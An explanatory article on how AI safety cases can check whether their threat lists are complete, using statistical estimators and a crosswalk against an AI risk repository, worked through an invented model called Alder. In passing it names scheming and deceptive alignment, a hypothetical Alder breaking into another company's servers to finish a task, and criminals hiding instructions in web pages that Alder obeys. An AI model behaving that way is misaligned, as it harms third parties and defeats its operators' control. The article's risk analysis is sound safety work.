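# Checking an AI safety case's list of threats against risk catalogues, expert panels and independent reviewers

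## What does a safety case claim when it treats its threat list as complete?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Industries in which a failure can kill people have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and fields including aviation, rail and self-driving cars have also adopted them. Researchers began serious work around 2024 on what a safety case might look like for frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

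*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which model the case covers, who it is released to, with which safeguards and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly probability of one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, such as test results or expert judgement. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

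It is hard to prove that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do, although practitioners mostly think they work. Critics complain that safety cases give false assurance, which can happen when the list of threats is incomplete.

### How a list of threats turns into an argument

A threat is a way in which the AI system could contribute to serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or its own conduct. One example is criminals using a model to break into hospital computers. A pathway is a specific sequence of steps that leads from a threat to harm. For instance, a gang asks the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the model finds it, and the gang locks the patient records and demands a ransom. One threat usually has several pathways. AI developers tend to speak of "threat models" or "risk models", and safety engineers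 of "hazardous events", to mean roughly the same thing. The threat list is the set of threats that a safety case sets out to address.

A claim like "deployment poses no unacceptable risk" is too broad to test directly, so the developer splits it into one sub-claim for each threat on the list, then keeps splitting until a test or an expert judgement can settle each piece. Safety engineers call this decomposition.

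The catch is in the logic of the split. Suppose the list has three threats and the developer shows, beyond dispute, that none of them poses unacceptable risk. It does not follow that the system poses none. Searching three rooms shows that a house is empty only if the house has three rooms. To get from the sub-claims to the top claim, the developer needs a further premise: that the list leaves out nothing that matters to the conclusion. This premise is the completeness claim. (The developer also needs the individually acceptable risks to stay acceptable when added together, which is a separate problem.)

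A safety case can state its completeness claim explicitly, as a "side-claim" attached to the step that divides the top claim, or leave it unwritten. The argument depends on the claim either way. Feakins and colleagues give a worked example in which the goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact" rests on two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They offer the two as examples, not as a full list. A developer who copied the argument unchanged would show only that these two events will not cause a catastrophe.

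### The cyber misuse template

A published template shows what happens when people try to write the completeness claim down. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it for an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do the harm, even with no safeguards in place. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, then took the template and asked how much confidence it could bear. In their presentation the top of the argument has three claims:

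- **Top claim:** deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Conventional attacks:** the system would not "uplift" attackers who use known kinds of attack, that is, would not make them markedly more capable, even without safeguards.
- **Novel attacks:** the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks that do not resemble any known kind.

Every attack is either conventional or novel, so Goemans and colleagues can fairly say, without needing evidence, that the two branches cover every possible attack. But all the difficulty is in the novel branch, which stands for whatever nobody can list in advance.

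The conventional branch lists threats that each combine an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must justify this selection too, which adds a new completeness claim. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" entries, those that require the least sophisticated skills. They reason that if the system cannot help with these, another area of high concern is unlikely. This reasoning works when the other attacks are harder versions of the same thing, but less well when they differ in kind. A model too weak to find software flaws might still write a million convincing phishing emails. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask for further work on AI that makes attacks larger or more frequent without making anyone more skilled.

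For the novel branch, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence instead of a list. The evidence should show that the developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if something new turns up, and can take the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its own product. Feakins and colleagues also object to the form of this branch, because it places evidence directly under a claim without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

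Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps, with hypothetical details. In their version, the developer shows that it can detect a novel type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It also shows that such an attack would do no more than a billion dollars of damage in that time, since no past novel attack has done more. They point out that their fragment counts only monetary harm. The argument also becomes circular if a doubt remains about the monitoring, because someone must then assess how much risk that doubt carries, which means estimating the harm from an attack that nobody has yet conceived of.

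The claim in the branch on novel attacks therefore goes further than its evidence. Monitoring and an off switch can support the claim "we would notice a new kind of attack and stop it in time", but not the claim "the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

Similar completeness claims appear throughout the template. The whole safety case, above the cyber branch, depends on the claim that the developer has identified all major risk domains. Goemans and colleagues would draw on outside assessments, government bodies and formal hazard analysis to support it. Further down, they need complete lists of the relevant aspects of the test tasks and of the reasons a test might understate a model's abilities, and they assume without evidence that both lists are complete. In their conclusion, they call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

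### Why a missing threat is unlike weak evidence

A reviewer can locate weak evidence in a safety case because it appears under the claim it supports. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help attackers and cite a test that was too easy to fail or too hard to pass. The reviewer can point to that test and register a reason for doubt, which safety engineers call a defeater. If the developer overlooks a threat, the document contains no claim, test or number about it to challenge, and looks the same as it would if the threat did not exist.

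More testing does not fix an omission from the threat list, because developers test for the threats they have listed. Another year of work strengthens the argument about each listed threat and impresses readers more, without correcting the omission.

The arithmetic of confidence makes the same point. Barrett and colleagues apply a method from Assurance 2.0, an existing approach to building and challenging safety cases. If a claim C rests on sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ together with a side-claim W, and all of these are independent, then

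P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

When the side-claim W is the completeness claim, confidence in the top claim cannot exceed confidence in the list, however good the tests are. An author who leaves W out of the document in effect sets confidence in it to 1. High confidence is hard to reach even with everything written down. For one small fragment with seven components, four of them side-claims, Barrett and colleagues calculate that each component would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall.

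The formula treats a false completeness claim as the failure of the whole case, though a threat missing from the list may be harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, attach little significance to the figures' absolute values and recommend using them only to compare arguments. W sets an upper limit on the result whatever the exact numbers are.

### An invented case, and three kinds of omission

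A made-up example is easier to take apart than a real one. Suppose a developer called Northmere wants to sell access to a new model, Alder, for twelve months. Customers reach Alder over the internet and cannot download it. It writes text and code, browses the web and operates software on the customer's behalf. Northmere's top claim is that this deployment poses no unacceptable risk of severe harm, and its threat list has three entries:

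1. cyber misuse;
2. chemical and biological misuse;
3. Alder acting against its operators.

Suppose Northmere's reviewers are 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims. Multiplying these gives about 86% confidence in all three together. If the reviewers are only 80% confident that the list is complete, the figure drops to about 69%, and even perfect tests on all three threats could raise it only to 80%.

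Northmere's list can fail in three ways. One is an **omitted category**, a whole kind of threat that the list does not mention. The list covers two kinds of misuse and one kind of misconduct, but no malfunctions. If hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and power companies all come to run on Alder, one faulty update could disable them all at once, without an attacker or a scheming model.

An **omitted pathway** is a route to harm that is missing from the threat list even though its category is included. Northmere's cyber team considered criminals who ask Alder for help, but not criminals who hide instructions in a web page, which Alder then reads and obeys while working for an innocent customer. Such omissions are easy to miss because a reviewer who looks for "cyber" finds it on the list and moves on.

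*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a real instance in an argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. One branch of the argument was that harm from scheming cannot arise if a model lacks both stealth (roughly, the ability to hide what it does) and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances). Nobody had shown that every pathway to such harm requires those two abilities. The complete safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, filled this gap by examining the pathways and adding controls for them.

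A **wrongly dismissed threat** is one that somebody considered and set aside for a bad reason. Northmere discussed the use of Alder for mass political manipulation and dropped the threat because the terms of service forbid that use, but forbidding it does not prevent it. This should be the easiest of the three kinds to catch, if the developer wrote the reason down.

Whether an omission is a missing pathway or a missing category depends on how broadly the list describes its threats. Suppose that Alder, during a legitimate task, breaks into another company's servers because that is the quickest way to finish it. No human attacker is misusing Alder, and it is arguably not acting against its operators either. This could be an omitted pathway or an omitted category, depending on how broadly one reads the first and third entries. The published cyber template has a similar gap. Its entries all begin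 with a human attacker. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described AI systems that act on their own as still speculative and left them to future research.

### How developers draw up their lists

Northmere's list is short, and so are the lists real developers use. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a company-wide policy that names the dangers the company watches for and what it will do about them. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to start from these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons in some form, and two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, cover persuasion or manipulation. Meta's policy covers two threats (cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks), while Google DeepMind's covers five.

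Developers may have good reasons to differ, since their models and customers differ, but they seldom state those reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that rates AI risk management, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got above 10% for explaining what they had excluded. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as plausibility and severity, but don't show why the excluded risks fail them. Cohere says it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because the studies of these dangers are methodologically immature. That looks like a candidate for wrongful dismissal, because immature research makes the size of a threat uncertain without showing that the threat is small.

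Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers mention drawing up their threat lists through workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussion and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. He concludes that developers cannot be highly confident on this basis that they have missed nothing significant. Mylius is arguing for a structured method, STPA, and a good workshop may well find more hazards than a bad application of it. His criticism still matters, because without a described method an outsider cannot tell which parts of the problem the experts considered.

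Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies commit to searching for kinds of risk not yet on their lists. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process meant to find them. The scores measure only what the frameworks commit to, so a company may do more than its score suggests.

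Some developers acknowledge that their threat lists may be incomplete. Magic, a coding-model company, writes of "at least four threat models", G42 of "an initial list", and Google DeepMind of "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A developer that argues from such a list to "no unacceptable risk" in a safety case has to treat the list as complete, and so no longer acknowledges that there may be other threats.

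The scores describe the frameworks of 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, so its scores may not apply to the new version. Feakins and colleagues, writing in 2026, still find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. They ask whether the developer should decide, or the regulator that may one day have to judge the case.

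## How can anyone estimate what is missing from a list?

People can infer something about the threats missing from a list by counting what several searches found. Biologists have estimated fish stocks this way since 1896, and software engineers later adopted the method to estimate how many defects their reviewers had missed. All such estimates depend on assumptions, and most of those assumptions do not hold for threat lists.

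### Recall against a reference list

Recall is the share of entries on a reference list that also appear on the list under test. Suppose an outside catalogue contains 40 threats that apply to Alder, the invented model from the previous section. If Northmere's expanded threat list covers 30 of them, its recall is 75%. The ten unmatched entries are useful even if the percentage isn't, because Northmere can add each one or write down why it doesn't matter.

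Recall measures omissions only against the reference list. A threat missing from both lists doesn't affect the figure, so Northmere could score 100% and still have a dangerous gap. It could also score 100% by picking a short catalogue, or by copying the catalogue before making the comparison.

A record of real accidents makes a better reference, because it doesn't depend on what anybody thought of beforehand. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) describe a measure that the safety researcher J. Suokas proposed in 1985, the share of hazards in accident reports that the safety analysis had identified. They warn that even after a system is retired, its accidents may not have exposed every hazard. A developer writing a safety case for a new model has almost no accident record for it.

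### Adding more searchers

The detection probability of a check is the chance that it finds an omission that is really there. If one searcher finds a given omission with probability p, she misses it with probability 1 − p. If n searchers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each searcher independently has a 30% chance of finding a given threat (p = 0.3), the chance that at least one finds it is 66% with three searchers, 83% with five and 97% with ten. On these figures, a developer could reach almost any level of assurance by hiring more searchers.

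The formula holds only if one searcher's failure to find an omission doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Suppose instead that 0.3 is an average over two kinds of omission. Half are fairly obvious, and each searcher finds them 60% of the time. The other half lie outside everyone's training, and nobody finds them. One searcher still finds 30% of the omissions on average, but five together find 49% instead of 83%, and a hundred find 50%.

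### Estimating a total from the overlap between two teams

So far p has been a guess. Capture-recapture estimates it from the searches themselves. Suppose Northmere asks two teams to list, separately, the pathways by which Alder could cause severe harm. Team A finds 20, Team B finds 15, and 10 pathways appear on both lists. Team A therefore found 10 of Team B's 15, or two-thirds. If Team B's pathways are a fair sample of all the pathways there are, Team A found about two-thirds of everything, and its 20 pathways are two-thirds of 30:

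N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 25 different pathways, so about five are missing from both. This method, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, assumes that the teams work independently, that every pathway is equally easy to find, and that the number of pathways is finite and doesn't change during the search.

The estimate is shaky when the numbers are small, and if the lists have nothing in common it divides by zero. The usual repair is the Chapman correction,

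N ≈ (20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5,

which leaves 4.5 missing. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, argue that Chapman's figure is often too small. They treat the total as unknown and calculate a probability for each possible value. For two teams that each try to find everything, and with almost no prior opinion about the total, their formulas give 6.6 missing pathways here, with a standard deviation of about 5. So "five missing" means something like two to twelve, even if every assumption holds.

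If the teams again find 20 and 15 pathways, but 14 appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to (20 × 15) / 14 ≈ 21.4. The teams found 21 different pathways, so almost nothing seems to be missing.

Shared reading can produce exactly this result. Suppose 30 pathways exist and a well-known report describes 14 of them. Both teams copy all 14 from the report, then Team A thinks of six more and Team B thinks of a different one. Their lists of 20 and 15 have 14 pathways in common, all from the report, and nine pathways are still missing from both. On the 16 pathways outside the report, the teams found six and one with none in common, which gives no reason to think they had nearly finished.

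Northmere could check for this by removing everything that came from a common source and running the estimate on the remainder. The Chapman correction would then give six missing pathways here, which is still short of nine but far closer than a fraction of one. With more lists, statisticians can also use models that allow the lists to depend on one another. The best way to choose among these models remains uncertain, according to *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*, a 2022 simulation study from epidemiology.

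### Why the estimates usually come out too low

Two teams can miss the same threats even if they haven't read the same things, because some threats are harder to think of. Suppose that 15 of the 30 pathways are easy, with each team finding them 80% of the time, and 15 are hard, with each team finding them 20% of the time. The teams never communicate. On average each finds 15 pathways, with about 10 in common, so together they find about 20. This gives an estimated total of 22, or about two missing, when about ten are missing, nearly all of them hard. The estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from easy pathways, and the calculation assumes the hard ones are just as easy to find.

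Webster and Kemp acknowledge this limitation. They advise treating the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others, and warn that the method fails worst when a whole group of items is much harder to find than the rest. HRDAG (2015), a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, explains that lists of homicides tend to contain well-known victims who died in daylight, in cities, in front of witnesses. Two organisations can compile their lists separately and still both miss a killing in a remote village. The equivalent for AI might be a threat that has never made the news and belongs to no established research field.

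Matching is another source of error, because two teams rarely describe a threat in the same words. In the defence project that Caseley and colleagues studied, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other listed "human error". An assessor could count three matches, one or none. In Northmere's case, a strict assessor who accepts only eight matches estimates that 10.5 pathways are missing, while a generous one who accepts twelve estimates two. Threat lists tend to use broad labels such as "cyber misuse", which make generous matching, and therefore a low estimate, more likely.

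Specialisation inflates the estimate. If Northmere gives one team the cyber threats and the other the biological ones, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will produce a very large total. Dividing the work like this is a sensible way to find threats, but it makes the estimate unreliable.

The requirement of a fixed total is perhaps the hardest to meet. A document's defects stay the same while inspectors read it, but the number of threat pathways will change as customers connect Alder to new tools and attackers invent new uses for it. The total also depends on the level of detail, since anyone can split one pathway into five narrower ones. The "30" in the example is best read as the number of pathways that teams like these could find today at this level of detail. It excludes threats that nobody can yet conceive of.

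### How the estimates did when the truth was known

The best evidence comes from software inspection, in which several people read a document separately and list its defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected the documents in 1994 and 1995, with usable results from six to eight inspectors per document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from these inspectors and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the known number.

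For teams of two inspectors, the median Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 45% too low, which would put the total for a document with 30 defects at about 17. Two other estimators that gave fairly steady results were 36% and 52% too low. With three inspectors, the same estimators were still 28% to 34% too low. Estimators by the statistician Anne Chao were closer on average but occasionally produced very large overestimates. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommend a "jackknife" estimator, which uses the number of inspectors who found each defect and allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

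Briand and colleagues tried scaling the estimates up by the average error of past inspections, but this failed. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, while those that had been moderately low became too high. They also cite an earlier study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. A median of zero can hide large errors in both directions, but the result still weakens the case for replacing judgement with a formula.

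These estimates are usually too low, but not always. Briand and colleagues describe an experiment on program code in which estimates of the Lincoln-Petersen type were consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects.

A poor estimate may still be good enough for some decisions. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by two people and tested whether capture-recapture estimates led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version did best, and it did better than the common practice of never inspecting again. The result depends on how realistic the simulated inspectors were, but it suggests that a high estimate of missing threats is a good reason to keep searching, even though a low one is weak evidence that the search can stop.

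Hazard analysis is closer to the problem of a threat list, and there the evidence is much thinner. Caseley and colleagues applied capture-recapture to two contractors who were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Independent safety auditors matched the two hazard lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end:

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
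|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

About 20 hazards seemed to be missing at the midpoint, and only one by the end. The estimate fell partly because the ministry dropped some optional features, and Caseley and colleagues think the analysis had also matured. They found it encouraging that both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, with similar methods and staff. That similarity helps make a comparison of the contractors fair, but it is also a reason to doubt the capture-recapture estimate, because people with the same methods and checklists tend to find the same hazards. Nobody knows the true number of hazards, so the study cannot show whether the final estimate was right.

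No one seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for the threat list of a frontier AI safety case.

### Counting what turned up only once

Testers of AI systems have used a related idea. If they keep finding new kinds of failure that each appear only once, there are probably many more they haven't found. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, a 2025 paper on measuring how much language models know, explains that items seen once or twice indicate a much larger set of equally rare items that happened not to appear.

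The best-known version is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma code and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose testers file 200 reports of Alder failing, and 12 kinds of failure appear in exactly one report each. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure is 12/200, or 6%.

Chao's estimator estimates the number of unseen kinds of failure rather than a probability. If f₁ kinds appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, at least about f₁² / (2f₂) kinds remain unseen. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is 144/12 = 12 unseen kinds. This is a lower bound because the counts give no evidence of very rare kinds.

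Good-Turing estimates from small samples come with only a weak guarantee. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical bound on their error. At 95% confidence, the bound for 200 reports is 36 percentage points either way, so if the estimate is 6%, the true figure could be as high as 42%. For 10,000 reports, the bound is about 5 points. The typical error is smaller, but a safety case would need a separate argument to rely on that.

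Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the method for a developer who wants to check the results repeatedly and stop when they are good enough. Repeated checking normally invalidates a statistical guarantee, because the developer may stop when the results look good by chance, but their bound holds across all the checks at once. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and an algorithm had sorted them into 538 kinds. When they drew sessions at random from this set, they needed 3,045 on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Because they had the whole set, they knew the true chance throughout, and in 97% of trials it never rose above the bound.

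This result is stronger than anything in hazard analysis, but it covers only failures that occur in ordinary use at a measurable rate. To use it, a developer must sample tasks as customers will set them, or know exactly how the test tasks differ from those. The result also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every failure is unique and the chance of a new one stays at 5% however long testing lasts. They also say that the method does not account for how much harm each failure does. No amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the tests could do unlimited damage, and most threats in a frontier safety case are of that sort.

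### What a clean result is worth

In practice, most checks on a threat list end without a statistical estimate. A reviewer searches for omissions and either finds something material or does not. Bayes' rule gives the value of a clean result. Let π be the chance, before the check, that something material is missing, and let d be the detection probability of the check. If the check never raises a false alarm, the chance that something is still missing after a clean result is

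π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

Suppose Northmere's reviewers think there is a 30% chance that the list omits something material, and they commission a check that would find such an omission half the time. Out of 100 such lists, 30 would have an omission, and the check would catch 15 of them. It would find nothing in the other 15 or in the 70 complete lists. So if the check finds nothing, there is still a 17.6% chance (15 in 85) that the list omits something material.

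The value of a second check depends on how well it finds what the first one missed:

| Checks, all with clean results | Chance that something material is missing |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One check, d = 0.5 | 17.6% |
| A second, independent check, d = 0.5 | 9.7% |
| A second check that finds a fifth of what the first one misses | 14.6% |
| A second check with the same blind spots | 17.6% |

The check in the last row might be excellent by itself and might cost as much as the first, but it adds nothing, because every omission it could find would already have been found. When a developer lists five clean reviews, the relevant question about each is what it could have found that the others could not. Even if the checks were fully independent, Northmere would need three clean ones of this quality to get down to about 5%.

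Both the starting probability and the detection probability are open to dispute. A sceptic who starts at 60% instead of 30% is still at 43% after one check that finds nothing. The detection probability is even harder to defend, because few people have measured it for threat lists. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average, but those inspectors were checking a finished document, which is a different task from imagining a new threat.

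A developer such as Northmere could measure the detection probability by deleting a few real threats from its list, giving the list to reviewers who don't know about the deletions, and counting how many they notice. Software engineers have tried the equivalent since 1972, when Mills proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. Briand and colleagues report the main objection, that testers find planted defects much more easily than natural ones. The same would probably hold for threats, because Northmere can delete only threats it has already thought of, and a reviewer is likely to have thought of them too. The measured detection rate is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the true one.

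## What can a comparison with an AI risk repository find?

To measure recall, Northmere needs a reference list that somebody else compiled. An obvious choice is the AI Risk Repository, a free database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they gathered published lists of AI risks, copied out the entries and sorted them into categories. The database holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, and they recommend the categories as a checklist for developers and as a way to structure safety cases.

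A crosswalk is an entry-by-entry comparison of a threat list with an outside list, such as an AI risk repository. It takes little work and is much better at finding omitted categories than omitted pathways.

### How the researchers built it

On 4 April 2024 the team searched a database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for English-language frameworks, taxonomies and reviews of AI risk. The search, citations and expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after screening 7,945 records, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything useful, and left the other 9,343 unread. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

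The target was to catch 95% of the relevant records. As a test, four key papers the team already knew about had to turn up, but only three did. The program had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down the queue. When the reviewers switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper appeared among the first two records. This is a small, real example of the planted-threat test from the previous section.

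Since then the repository has grown through recommendations. By December 2025 people had suggested 122 more documents, and the team had accepted 31. Slattery and colleagues describe no second systematic search, so coverage of anything published after April 2024 depends on what people recommended. Version 4 came out in December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the initiative's site index listed nothing newer in August 2026. The team had planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), but published only two.

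The team sorted the entries in two ways. One, the domain taxonomy, classifies them by the kind of hazard or harm. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and repeatedly revised the categories where entries didn't fit. The biggest change was adding a domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team could place 1,506 of the entries (87%) in it. The rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

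The causal taxonomy classifies entries by how the risk comes about. The team could place 1,480 of them (86%):

| Question | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

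Northmere can use these three questions to find a gap in its list before it opens the longer taxonomy. Its two misuse entries describe humans who do harm on purpose after deployment, and its third describes an AI system that does harm in pursuit of a goal. Nothing on the list is unintentional, although unintentional harm makes up about a third of the repository's coded entries. The gap includes the malfunctions that Northmere forgot.

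### How much a single list leaves out

The typical document in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20, and the narrowest covers one. When the first version of the repository appeared in 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. That figure is probably the share of subdomains missed, since the broadest document in that version covered 16 of the 23 that existed then.

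Some of these documents cover few subdomains because they address a narrow topic and weren't meant to list every risk, not because they are careless. Hammond and colleagues cover one subdomain because their report is about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, and Coghlan's 2023 paper covers only environmental harm. The omissions are a problem only if a developer builds its threat list from one or two familiar documents and copies their gaps without noticing.

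Some risks are missing from nearly all the documents. Multi-agent risks, the subject of the Hammond report, appear in five documents (7%), and the welfare of AI systems appears in two (3%). At the other extreme, 63% of documents cover unfair discrimination and 60% cover cyberattacks and weapons.

### One new subdomain in 948 entries

The team drew up 23 subdomains from the first 777 entries. After another 948 entries, it had added only one, multi-agent risks, for a total of 24. This may suggest, but does not establish, that researchers have nearly run out of new kinds of risk.

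This argument has some merit. The later documents include work on robots, on AI systems that run scientific experiments, and on hundreds of real incidents, and almost everything in them fitted an existing subdomain. If a whole domain had been missing in 2024, 31 more documents would probably have exposed it.

But the method makes new subdomains rare. A coder looks for the existing subdomain that fits best, and the broad ones fit nearly anything. Papers on AI-designed toxins, drone swarms and hacked dams would all go into subdomain 4.2, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", even if the danger were new. The number of subdomains is also partly an editorial choice. The team merged an early draft's subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons into 4.2, and split another subdomain in two because it mixed the aims of AI systems with their abilities.

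Chao's estimator, from the previous section, shows how misleading the count can be. It depends on the number of kinds seen exactly once, and no subdomain in the current database appears in only one document, so the estimated number of unseen subdomains is zero. That is hard to believe, because a coder may file an unfamiliar risk in the nearest broad subdomain, where it isn't counted as a new kind seen once.

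The one added subdomain covers multi-agent risks. All five documents on these risks date from 2024 or later, and none was among the 43 in the first version. Perhaps earlier authors did raise such risks and coders filed them elsewhere. Either way, a developer whose list covered all 23 subdomains of August 2024 could still have had no entry for what happens when thousands of AI agents interact.

A better test of saturation would work at a finer level than subdomains, by counting how many of the 200 or so entries added in December 2025 describe a pathway that no earlier entry describes. Slattery and colleagues report no such count. Without one, the slow growth is decent evidence that the repository has no large gap among published topics, but almost no evidence about pathways.

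### A crosswalk for Alder

Northmere should settle the repository version, the scope and the definition of severe harm before it compares anything, or it may be tempted to adjust them later to get rid of awkward results. It chooses Version 4 and keeps the same scope as before. Suppose it defines severe harm as at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage during the twelve-month deployment.

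Next, it maps each threat to every subdomain whose definition the threat meets. Cyber misuse goes to 4.2, as does chemical and biological misuse. Alder acting against its operators goes to 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". All three also belong under 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", because that definition includes abilities that a criminal or a misaligned system could use. The list therefore covers three of the 24 subdomains, a recall of 12.5%.

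For each of the other 21 subdomains, Northmere must either add a threat or write down why it is leaving that subdomain out. "Missing" in the table means the team found no good reason to leave it out.

| Subdomain | Decision | Reason, or threat to add |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Covered | Cyber misuse; chemical and biological misuse |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Covered | Alder acting against its operators |
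| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Covered | All three threats |
| 1.2 Toxic content | Missing | Alder encourages self-harm in conversations with many users |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | Missing | Criminals hide instructions in web pages that Alder reads |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Missing | Many engineers rely on the same wrong calculation |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Missing | Political manipulation sets off mass violence |
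| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Missing | Automated scams cost victims over a billion dollars |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Missing | Ambulance dispatchers can no longer work without Alder |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Missing | One faulty update disables hospitals and power companies |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Missing | Copies of Alder working for different customers set off a chain of failures |
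| 1.1 Discrimination; 1.3 unequal performance; 2.1 privacy; 6.6 environmental harm | Excluded | Harm from this one product stays below the threshold |
| 3.2 Loss of consensus reality; 5.2 loss of human agency | Excluded | Too slow to reach the threshold in twelve months |
| 6.1 Power centralisation; 6.2 inequality; 6.3 devaluation of human effort | Excluded | Effects of the whole industry, which Alder barely changes |
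| 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 7.4 lack of transparency | Excluded | Conditions that make other threats worse; Northmere deals with them under those threats |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Excluded | The case concerns harm to people |

Northmere classifies three subdomains as covered, eight as missing and 13 as excluded. The eight missing subdomains include all three omissions described in the first section, though Northmere found two of them by luck.

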